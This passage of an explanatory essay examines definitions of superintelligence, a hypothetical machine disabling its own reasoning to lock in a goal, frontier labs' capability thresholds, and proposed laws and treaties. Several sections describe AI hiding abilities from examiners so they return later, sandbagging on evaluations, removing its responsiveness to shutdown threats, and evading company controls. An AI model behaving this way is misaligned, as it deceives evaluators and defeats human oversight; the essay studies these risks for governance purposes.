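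A longer list of domains does not necessarily raise the machine's score, however. If each of the five domains is split into ten parts, a machine that has lost all ethical reasoning scores zero in ten domains out of fifty, which is the same proportion as one out of five. It reaches 98 percent only if it has lost just one of the ten parts of ethical reasoning.

A machine that cannot question its own final goals may lose only a small part of its ethical reasoning, since it may still judge everyone else's goals very well. If questions about its own goals make up a tenth of the domain, its ethical reasoning score on the short list falls from 130 to 117.

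| What the machine loses | Domains on the list | Average score | Share above 100 | Share at 120 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ethical reasoning | 5 | 104 | 80% | 80% |
| All of ethical reasoning | 50 | 104 | 80% | 80% |
| A tenth of ethical reasoning | 5 | 127.4 | 100% | 80% |
| A tenth of ethical reasoning | 50 | 127.4 | 98% | 98% |

The machine's average score across domains depends only on how much ability it has lost, as long as dividing the list more finely doesn't change the weights. But the same small loss can leave the machine ahead in 100, 98 or 80 percent of domains, depending on how finely someone divides the list and how large a lead they require. A definition that requires superiority in "virtually all" domains therefore gives no stable answer about a machine with one deliberate gap, unless it lists the domains.

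None of these figures reflects how much each subject affects what a machine does. Questions about its own goals might be a fiftieth of what it can think about, but the answers could still determine everything it does.

### Whether the disabled machine is still dangerous

A critic could try to dismiss the paperclip scenario by using Häggström's claim that a superintelligence must be able to reflect on its goals. On this argument, a machine that has disabled its ability to question its goal is no longer superintelligent, so warnings about superintelligence do not apply to it.

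One reply is that the machine was still superintelligent when it chose to disable part of its reasoning to lock in its goal. If its only goal at that moment was to make paperclips, then great intelligence and a pointless goal did coexist, however briefly, as the orthogonality thesis says they can. The critic can answer that reflection takes time and that the machine stopped reflecting before this could change its goal. The two sides would then have to agree on how long a superintelligence must keep a pointless goal to count as an example of the thesis.

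The reply does not show that the machine *remains* superintelligent. Parfit rejects a similar inference about rationality. It was rational for the man to take the drug, and it would be irrational for him to reverse its effects while the robber was still in the house, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Likewise, a machine's decision to become less intelligent may be brilliant without making the resulting machine any more intelligent. Armstrong makes the related point that a machine whose goal is to be much less efficient could start at any level of intelligence but would not stay there long.

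A better reply is that the machine may keep the abilities that make it dangerous. Bostrom allows that an agent could be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain", and he warns that systems can fall short of demanding standards of rationality and still be very powerful. For example, a machine that cannot evaluate whether paperclips are worth making keeps the abilities it needs to make them.

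Some gaps in reasoning could make a machine harder to control. Schelling observes that a threat of mutual destruction cannot deter an adversary who is not intelligent enough to understand it. If a machine had removed its own ability to respond to threats, people could no longer influence it by threatening to shut it down. They might still be able to shut it down, so the machine would be taking a risk. Parfit's man takes a similar risk, since he may hurt himself or his children before the police arrive.

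Other gaps would reduce the danger. A machine that could not model minds would be bad at deceiving its operators and predicting what they would do. But a machine that could once model people might work out a plan for dealing with them and write it down before deleting the ability. The plan would become outdated as people reacted to it, but it might work for long enough to do damage.

It would also be hard to verify that an AI had lost an ability. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that changes its goals to reassure others but hides a program that will later restore the old ones. The AI might not remember doing this, and might spend considerable resources searching itself for such a program. They discuss goals, but the same trick would work with abilities. An AI could truly lack an ability while examiners tested it, but have arranged for the ability to return after they left.

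The critic may be right that a system that disables part of its reasoning fails a strict definition of superintelligence, but may be wrong to conclude that it is less dangerous. Anyone who accepts that definition needs another term for a system that is nearly as capable and no safer.

### Whether a machine can lose one ability and keep the rest

The opposite objection is that a machine could not disable just one line of thought. To avoid thinking about a subject, it has to recognise the subject when it comes up, which seems to require some of the understanding it is trying to lose. Disabling that reasoning might also weaken other abilities.

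The behaviorist genie illustrates both difficulties. According to Arbital, the designers would need a reliable way to tell whenever the AI was trying to model a human, even as part of modelling something that humans partly affect, such as, presumably, traffic or the price of steel. Excluding distant alien civilisations might be much easier, because nobody has seen any, so the AI's other beliefs do not depend on them. Arbital also considers having people approve each new subject before the AI models it. If the AI tried to start on a new area of human modelling every second, these people would have to make 86,400 checks a day.

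The AI might also get around the restriction by building a second AI that could model people. Its designers would therefore have to control what it builds as well as what it thinks about.

A machine that tried to stop itself from questioning its own goal would face a similar problem. Even if it blocked every thought about that goal, it could judge the goal of an imaginary paperclip machine and then easily apply the same reasoning to itself. To prevent this, it would have to stop recognising that it was the same kind of machine. But it needs to know what kind of machine it is to predict its own behaviour, plan repairs and guess how others will treat it.

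Recognising a subject can be much easier than reasoning about it. A spam filter can spot a fraudulent message without being able to commit fraud. A machine could use a similarly crude filter on its own thoughts and accept some mistakes. Depending on how strict it was, the filter would block some useful thoughts or let some forbidden ones through. Many such failures would be tolerable if the filter were only meant to save effort, but a single failure might defeat its purpose if it were meant to protect the machine from a particular argument.

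A way of reasoning is much harder to isolate for deletion than the topics that researchers have filtered out of training data. Once it was deleted, the machine would not need a filter for thoughts it could no longer have. But if the machine kept learning, it might pick the ability up again, so it would still have to recognise the ability to avoid relearning it.

Losing an ability can also harm a system because of how other agents respond. Miller and colleagues describe an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid only the surrounding fields if he cannot tell which it is. If he knows the AI can lie, it cannot convince him of anything, so he always raids the fields.

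Now suppose everyone knows that the AI has made itself unable to lie. If the castle is strong, the AI will say so and the attacker will leave. If the castle is weak, the AI can only admit this or stay silent, and silence also reveals the weakness, so the AI can no longer keep it secret. If losing the castle counts as a loss of 100 and a raid as a loss of 10, the AI's average loss rises from 10 to 50.

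Under the breadth condition, whether a system still qualifies can depend on how many domains the loss affects. A machine that outperforms humans in all fifty domains on a list and then loses one still outperforms them in 98 percent. If nine other domains depend on that one and also fall below the human level, the figure drops to 80 percent, the same as for a machine that loses one domain on a list of five.

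## How company policies, laws and treaty proposals set capability thresholds

A law that banned superintelligence would need a test for it. The rules with the most practical effect in late 2026 don't need one, because companies set thresholds in single domains and legislators mostly limit or monitor computing power. The best-known texts that define superintelligence are a public statement, a Senate bill and a draft treaty, none of which is in force.

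### What the companies' thresholds require

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One shared element is a set of thresholds at which "specific AI capabilities would pose severe risk" and call for new safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these voluntary policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

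The table paraphrases the main thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025). OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use catastrophic weapons; at a higher level, replaces a world-leading specialist in making new ones | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the engineering without human help | Helps groups with low or medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
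| Cyber operations | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: does this against many hardened systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| AI research | Replaces all the company's research scientists and engineers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a skilled engineering assistant. Critical: a superhuman research scientist, or a fivefold speed-up | Automates the work of any AI research team at Google, or greatly speeds up AI progress |

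None of these thresholds requires a model to exceed humans in nearly every domain. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines each capability level as "the minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to cause it. The breadth condition instead disqualifies a model for abilities it lacks. *From AGI to ASI* was written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, so the company uses a very broad definition in its research and narrow thresholds in its safety policy.

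The thresholds for AI research come closest to requiring broad cognitive ability. To replace Anthropic's entire research staff, a model would have to choose promising questions, design experiments, write software and recognise misleading results, but it would not have to be good at diplomacy or medicine.

A model can also cross Anthropic's threshold by doubling the pace of AI progress. The policy illustrates this with a baseline year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, which together multiply effective computing power by 9. At double the pace, two such years of progress happen in one, multiplying effective computing power by 9 × 9 = 81. The doubling must also be plausibly due to automated research, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

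Anthropic concedes in the notes to its July 2026 revision that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the revision, a model has not crossed the threshold if AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be but other sources of progress slow down by as much, because the overall pace stays the same. That makes sense if the purpose is to detect runaway improvement, but two equally capable models could be classified differently because one arrived when computer chips were scarce.

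Anthropic has another threshold that depends partly on how people use a system. It applies to AI that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that has "moderate capacity" for pursuing goals on its own and for subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could greatly raise the odds of a later catastrophe through sabotage. A fairly ordinary model could therefore cross this threshold if a company let it help train its successors, even though a more capable model without such access would not.

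### How a company decides that a model has crossed a threshold

OpenAI first runs automated tests that have preset scores. A high score indicates that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group can order further work, such as expert attacks or laboratory studies, and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendations on safeguards.

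Astra, the first model to reach the Critical level, went through this process in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI immediately tightened security and paused internal work that did not meet the new standard. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold, and the company released it two days later.

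The evidence included Astra's score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On that test, Astra did much better than its predecessor and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it escaped from a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

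OpenAI's threshold refers to flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the published evidence describes only a few systems. Someone therefore had to judge that a model able to break into these could break into many others. The inference is reasonable, but even a precisely worded threshold leaves a lot to judgement.

Anthropic has moved further from fixed tests. In 2024 it replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because preset tests could miss new risks or signal danger too early. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that discusses whether its models have crossed any threshold. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out its earlier threshold for AI research had become increasingly difficult and required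 "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had already promised, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to write sabotage risk reports for all future models clearly more capable than that one, whether or not they crossed the threshold, so that it would not rely only on such assessments.

Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests with "alert thresholds" set below its critical levels, to give itself time to respond before a model reaches one. It acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. Each of the three companies decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold, although outsiders may contribute evidence or review the reasoning.

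The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and held back one large training run until 28 August. Anthropic lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt at each threshold, but does not promise to adopt them if its competitors do not. It commits to delaying development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead.

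OpenAI is also changing its rules. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the rewrite to models approaching or reaching thresholds that OpenAI had mostly devised in 2023.

### Texts that define superintelligence or generality

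The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably. The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", a strict breadth condition similar to Bostrom's. The introduction also praises innovative AI tools, which explains the strict condition, since the statement's supporters want to stop superintelligence without opposing AI in medicine or science.

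The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, has a lower bar. Its definition of superintelligence has three parts, and a system must meet all of them or be easy to modify so that it does:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks".
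- It could potentially modify or improve itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

The definition requires a system only to match humans, and only in "most" domains. Most researchers use the term AGI for systems that match humans. Developers' obligations would depend on training compute rather than on this definition. They would have to submit any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to a federal testing programme, partly to find out how close such models were to superintelligence.

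*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines superintelligence as a system with cognitive performance so far above the human level that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The definition names no domains, and any combination of skills that gave a system this capability would count, so it is close to the view that a few powerful abilities are enough.

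Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. It presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. Its drafters give two main reasons for relying on computing power: nobody knows how capable a system can become before it is too dangerous, and inspectors can find and count large collections of chips. The limits would also cover harmless systems, so the draft allows exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

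The EU's AI Act does not define superintelligence, but it has a test for generality. A general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Ordinary chatbots qualify, because competence is much easier to achieve than superiority. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, even if its training took that many operations.

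The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, although the developer can contest this and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act similarly applies to models trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations, if they are designed for general output and can be adapted to many tasks.

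In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, distinguishes three properties of AI systems: autonomy (the ability to act without supervision), generality (breadth of ability) and intelligence (competence at the tasks a system does). AlphaFold is highly intelligent in this sense but has little autonomy or generality. Aguirre argues that systems strong in one or two of these properties can be very useful and remain tools, whereas a system strong in all three could replace people and escape their control.

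He would regulate systems according to how many of the properties they have:

| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| One property | No requirement | Depends on the risk and the use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | A case that the risk of major harm is low enough, and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety plan | A much stronger case, close to a guarantee |

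He would prohibit all systems above a cap of 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 operations per second in use, until governments agreed to lift the cap. Developers of systems with all three properties would also face the strictest liability for harm.

### One imagined system under each rule

Suppose a company builds a language model that is better than every human at mathematics and cyber operations. It is competent in most other subjects but worse than an ordinary person at planning over weeks and at judging people. The company used 2 × 10^26 operations to train it on ordinary text and code, after removing dangerous biology from the data. The model can find and exploit software flaws without help.

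A second hypothetical model has the same two strengths, but its developer trained it only on mathematics and code, using 5 × 10^21 operations. Nobody knows whether so little training could produce such abilities. The comparison separates rules based on what a system can do from rules based on how much computing power was used to train it.

| Rule | Broad model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| Biology thresholds, all three companies | No | No |
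| Cyber threshold, Anthropic | None exists | None exists |
| Cyber threshold, OpenAI (Critical) | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber threshold, Google DeepMind | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| Highest AI research thresholds, all three companies | Only if it greatly speeds up AI progress | Only if it greatly speeds up AI progress |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No | No |
| Senate bill, definition of superintelligence | No | No |
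| Senate bill, testing programme | Yes | No |
| MIRI draft, definition of superintelligence | Probably not | Probably not |
| MIRI draft, limits on training | Prohibited without an exception | No |
| EU, general-purpose model | Yes | No |
| EU, systemic risk | Presumed | No |
| California | Yes | No |
| Aguirre | Strong in two properties | Strong in one |

None of the definitions of superintelligence clearly covers either model. The Senate bill excludes the broad model only because it cannot work towards broad objectives for long periods. The model might well match humans in "most" domains, since it is below them in just two areas. It might already qualify if a developer could easily fix its planning and it could then also modify itself, because the definition covers systems that are easy to modify.

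A model that plans poorly but can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems would still cross OpenAI's cyber threshold. A model can also cross it by devising and carrying out a whole attack from a high-level goal, which might be beyond one with weak planning.

How Aguirre's proposal would classify the broad model depends on what counts as autonomy. The model can break into a network unsupervised, a task that may take an hour, but it cannot manage a month-long project. If regulators counted the break-in as strong autonomy, the model would have all three properties and face much stricter rules.

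The laws and the MIRI draft treat the two models differently, although they are equally dangerous to computer networks. Anyone who built the narrow model would escape every rule in the table that depends on computing power. Only the cyber thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind would clearly cover it, and those bind only the companies that adopted them. But such a small, specialized model may be impossible to build, and computing power has the great advantage that regulators can measure it before a model exists.

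### Acting too late and acting too often

If a policy sets separate thresholds for different domains, it takes effect once an AI system reaches any one of them, while a policy that requires broad ability doesn't apply until the system has reached the threshold in nearly every domain. Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level in cyber operations when, according to Chandra and colleagues, autonomous AI agents had not yet made a major breakthrough in theoretical physics. A safeguard that depended on superiority in essentially all cognitive tasks would not have applied to Astra.

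A ban on development would also have to apply before the system exists. Nobody can test an unbuilt system in every domain, so officials would have to judge a project by its aims, as the *Statement on Superintelligence* seems to intend, or by a proxy such as computing power. If they judged by aims, a company could try to avoid the ban by saying it was building a very capable assistant.

The best defence of the breadth condition is that a threshold should match the response it triggers. Restricting who can use a hacking tool is a modest step that does relatively little harm if taken too early. A worldwide ban is drastic, and if it applied to any system with one superhuman ability, it would prohibit chess programs. The *Statement on Superintelligence* also raises the concern that machines will make humans economically obsolete, and people who share that fear have reason to care about breadth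 itself.

Testing errors affect the two approaches in opposite ways. Suppose each domain's test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly showing that a model has crossed the threshold, and that errors in different domains are independent. A harmless model then has about a 14 percent chance of triggering at least one safeguard by mistake if the list has three domains, and about a 64 percent chance if it has twenty.

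Suppose a model surpasses humans in all twenty domains, and each test has an independent 5 percent chance of missing this. A rule that requires success on all twenty tests will fail to detect the model about 64 percent of the time, or about 26 percent if the rule allows one failure. Real errors are probably related, because a model that deliberately underperforms may do so on many tests. But the calculation still shows why adding domains makes separate thresholds more cautious and a breadth condition less cautious.

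Domain thresholds can also miss risks outside the chosen domains. OpenAI's main list includes only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria keep the list short enough for the company to test every important model, but they exclude even serious dangers that nobody can measure yet.

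Persuasion was on OpenAI's list until April 2025. The company removed it because persuasion did not fit the criteria, and argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading and excluding key areas of risk. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, so a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything might trigger safeguards under Google DeepMind's framework but not under OpenAI's.

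Anthropic's policy has the opposite gap, with no formal threshold for cyber operations, although the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill. Companies can therefore act on a risk without a formal threshold, but nothing in the list requires them to. None of the three policies treats mathematics as a separate category either, though the cryptography findings of December 2026 show why mathematical ability might matter.

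To address some risks outside its main list, OpenAI keeps a second list of abilities that it studies but does not yet treat as thresholds. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. This ability triggers no safeguards on its own, but OpenAI warns that a model that also had strong cyber skills could get around the company's controls and undermine its ability to track every other risk. The second list therefore partly covers dangerous combinations of abilities, which separate thresholds tend to miss.

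Acting too often can hinder people doing useful work. Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed requests in a test of attempts to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI expected the new protections to create "more friction than we ultimately intend" and warned that they might stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Someone who repairs hospital software needs many of the same skills as someone who attacks it. OpenAI planned to extend access to the most advanced abilities beyond the first testers to more defenders.

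### Leaving one weakness in place

If a law against superintelligence defined it as superiority in all domains, a company could avoid the law by leaving its system bad at one thing. Requiring superiority in "essentially all" domains would make this harder, but several weaknesses might still be enough, and the company could choose ones that hardly reduced the system's usefulness or power. The system might excel at engineering and strategy but be unable to write poetry, judge wine or teach small children.

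Avoiding a domain threshold is less of a problem than avoiding a breadth condition, which a company can do while keeping a model's dangerous capabilities. If a company removes dangerous biology knowledge from a model to stay below a biology threshold, and the model really lacks that knowledge, the threshold has served its purpose.

Either kind of rule fails if the model's weakness is as easy to reverse as the unlearning that was undone with ten training examples. A missing ability to plan or remember might be even easier to add, as with the simple software that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. A company could sell a model without such software, call it incapable of long projects, and leave customers to add the software themselves.

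The Senate bill has a clause about systems that can be easily modified, although "easily" is vague. Training a system on ten examples would surely count as easy, but a new training run costing a billion dollars would not. OpenAI's framework also considers modified systems in its testing. Its evaluators test a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best available supporting software, and treat the result as a lower limit on what the model can do. If the company plans to release the model's weights, the evaluators may also train it further, as an attacker would.

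These methods work less well when the model hides an ability. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and includes it on its second list. It plans either to find a test that overcomes the problem or to assume a conservative upper limit on the model's true ability. For a cyber threshold, the second option means assuming the model may be better at hacking than its scores indicate. If superintelligence required broad ability, evaluators would have to make such an assumption for every domain in which the model did badly, and they could no longer treat an apparent weakness as proof that it was not superintelligent.

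Aguirre's proposal encourages developers to leave out one of three properties: intelligence, generality or autonomy. A system with great intelligence and generality but little autonomy, for example, would face lighter rules because he thinks people could keep it under control. But autonomy may be the easiest of the three to add, because a short program can feed a model's answers back to it as new instructions and let it continue without supervision. A regulator would therefore have to check how well the model worked with such a program, even if the developer sold it as a passive adviser.

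## Which of these disputes are about words

Two engineers who agree about everything a model can do may still argue about whether to call it superintelligent. If one of them also expects the model's weaknesses to disappear within a year and the other doesn't, they disagree about the model as well as the word, and agreeing on a definition won't settle their disagreement about the model.

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers offers a way to tell these situations apart. He starts with an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? James answered that he does if "go round" means passing from the north of the squirrel to the east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left. Everyone agrees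 about how the man and the squirrel moved, so once they separate the two meanings they have nothing left to argue about.

Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of an expression in the sentence. A dispute over the same sentence can therefore be verbal between some people but not between others. Two engineers might disagree about "This model is superintelligent" only because they define "superintelligent" differently, while a colleague might dispute it because she suspects that the model memorised the test answers.

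People can also seem to agree because they use the same word for different things. Someone who wants to stop AI at the human level and someone who worries only about systems that could destroy humanity might both sign a petition to ban superintelligence. They may not discover how little they agree on until a legislature drafts the ban.

### Barring the word

Chalmers's test has three steps:

1. The parties stop using the disputed word.
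2. They look for something they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute.
3. If they find it, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about that instead. If they find nothing, it probably was.

Roughly, one disagreement is part of another if reasonable people who came to agree on the first, whichever way they settled it, would then agree on the second. Two jurors who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer may also disagree about whether he held the knife, and agreeing about the knife might lead them to agree about the murder. A comparable disagreement is harder to find when people argue about whether Pluto is a planet. They may disagree about whether tradition or scientific usefulness should decide what "planet" means, but Chalmers does not count this because it bears on Pluto only through the meaning of the word.

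A variant of the test works for questions of the form "What is X?" Suppose one person says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. They can call these freedom₁ and freedom₂ and ask whether they disagree about either. If only one of them thinks moral responsibility requires freedom₂, they have found a real dispute.

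Yudkowsky gave similar advice in 2008. He suggested that people arguing about whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound should drop the word "sound" and say whether they mean vibrations in the air or someone's experience of hearing them.

Some people will insist that they still disagree about which of the two is *really* freedom. Chalmers replies that only questions of usage depend on the answer. If someone offered a prize for the right answer, the judges could pick the winner by studying how people use the word. The exact position of a particle is usually just as unimportant, but if it determined the path of an asteroid heading for Earth, studying language would not help us find that position.

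If a dispute is merely verbal, the right response seems to be to declare it over, as Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* adds that calling a dispute merely verbal carries a heavy burden of proof in philosophy, because it implies that careful people have been arguing pointlessly. Failing to find a remaining disagreement is weak evidence that a dispute is verbal if nobody looked very hard for one.

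The test can also fail when a word has no substitutes. In a language whose only moral term was "good", people who stopped using it might be unable to state their moral disagreements, but they would still have them.

### Four disputes without the word

Three numbered senses of "superintelligent" show how the test applies:

- Superintelligent₁ means far better than humans in virtually all domains.
- Superintelligent₂ means far better than humans in at least one domain that gives great power.
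- Superintelligent₃ means able to overpower humanity.

| System | Superintelligent₁ | Superintelligent₂ | Superintelligent₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess program | No | No | No |
| The best models of late 2026 | No | Arguably, in mathematics and cyber operations | Probably not |
| An imagined engineering AI without social skills | No | Yes | Disputed |

Among people who know the test results, the argument about whether current models are superintelligent is mostly about words. Someone who points to the famous mathematical problems that AI agents have solved is probably using the second sense, while someone who replies that the models are worse than good scientists at choosing research questions is using the first. Both can accept every entry for these models in the table.

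Aguilera Briones describes a similar pattern in arguments about AGI. In 2023, when researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, people largely agreed about what the model did but not about whether that amounted to general intelligence. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones also applied several kinds of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

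| What the definition measures | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Position on a ladder of capability levels | No |
| Profile of human mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Economic effects | Unclear without evidence that AI replaces workers |

Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so other people might reach different verdicts. But these definitions measure different things, so more test results would not reconcile them.

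People can ask how long current models' weaknesses will last, whether simple software could fix them, and how well success at checkable tasks predicts performance on other tasks without deciding whether the models are superintelligent. A company also has to decide which safeguards a model needs, whatever it calls the model.

The dispute over whether narrow systems can be superintelligent is only partly about words. Nobody disputes that Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess and could do nothing else, so whether to call it a "domain-specific" superintelligence, as Erler and Müller do, is a matter of usage. But people who agree that the engineering AI is superintelligent₂ and not superintelligent₁ can still disagree about whether it could use its engineering skill to acquire or hire the abilities it lacks before anyone stopped it.

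Whether this factual disagreement is part of the original dispute depends on why someone uses the word "superintelligent." Someone who reserves it for machines that could become very powerful would stop applying it to the engineering AI if they learned that all its plans would fail for lack of social skills, but someone who uses it for outstanding skill in a named field would still call the machine an engineering superintelligence.

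The parties may need to apply the test twice to a machine that has disabled part of its reasoning. After they bar "superintelligent", they may still argue about whether the machine *has* the ability to weigh threats, and "has" is ambiguous too. Chalmers recommends repeating the test in such cases. Without either word, they can say that the machine ignores threats now, that it would weigh them well if an engineer restored a certain module, and that it will never restore the module itself. If they agree on all three points, they have no reason to keep arguing about whether the machine qualifies.

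They would probably disagree about some of it, because it is hard to establish what a machine will never do. There are factual questions about how quickly the ability could return, who could restore it and what the machine can do in the meantime. Someone deciding whether to connect the machine to the internet needs answers to these more than a verdict on whether it is still superintelligent.

Of the four disputes, the one about ethical reasoning is the least about words. Suppose two people accept two definitions of superintelligence, one that includes ethical reasoning among its domains and one that doesn't. A machine that was brilliant at everything except ethics would meet only the second, so they could stop arguing about whether to call it superintelligent. But they might still disagree about whether anyone could build such a machine, whether skill at ethical reasoning comes with the other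 skills, or whether a machine that reasoned well about ethics would act on its conclusions.

Part of that disagreement may be impossible to state without moral words, since moral realists and their opponents need words such as "ought" and "right" to explain what divides them. If they had nothing left to say once all such words were barred, that would not show that they agreed, because the words might have no substitutes. The practical question of how well a machine should reason about ethics before people let it make important decisions does not depend on the definition.

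### When the word itself matters

Chalmers thinks some verbal disputes matter. A dispute over whether an act is "murder" can be about the meaning of the word and still determine how long someone spends in prison. Words such as "torture" also carry a judgement, so whether a community calls an act torture can change how people feel about it.

The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue that people can express a real disagreement by using the same word in different senses. In one example they discuss, two sports commentators argue about whether Secretariat, a racehorse, was one of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. The commentators agree about everything the horse did but disagree about what "athlete" should mean, which may matter to them because calling someone a great athlete honours them. Plunkett and Sundell call this *metalinguistic negotiation*, in which people use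 a word to argue about how it should be used.

Some arguments about whether a model is superintelligent are also disagreements about what to do with it. A safety officer who calls a model superintelligent may want the company to restrict access to it, and an engineer who denies it may want to release the model on schedule. Each could be right by their own definition and still seriously disagree with the other about what to do. They would usually do better to argue about access directly, unless a company policy already restricts access to "superintelligent" models, because then the decision depends on whether the word applies.

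Numbered senses also help in checking arguments. An argument fails if a key word changes meaning between premises, and Müller and Cannon think "intelligence" does so in the argument that AI could cause extinction. Showing that people could not control a superintelligent₁ machine does not show that they could not control a superintelligent₂ one.

A rule takes effect through its wording, so a court can't set aside a dispute about the words. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose to ban any AI system that meets either of two conditions:

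- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or people can easily modify it to do so.
- It could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The bill therefore combines a weak breadth condition with a test of power. The breadth condition does not require a system to exceed humans, and "a broad range" is much less than "virtually all". Developers who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The best models of late 2026 already match people in many domains. Two lawyers could agree about everything such a model can do and disagree only about whether this amounts to "a broad range", and the answer could determine whether someone goes to prison.

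### The renaming of AI in 2026

In autumn 2026, the US government changed its word for AI, although the systems stayed the same. On 22 September, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reported President Donald Trump's plan to use the new term in official documents. Trump then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that "super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes.

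A week after the speech, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and does not change the wording of any statute.

The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever US law already defines as AI. *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* describes AI as "a machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The definition requires no particular level of ability, so a simple spam filter could count as Super Intelligence.

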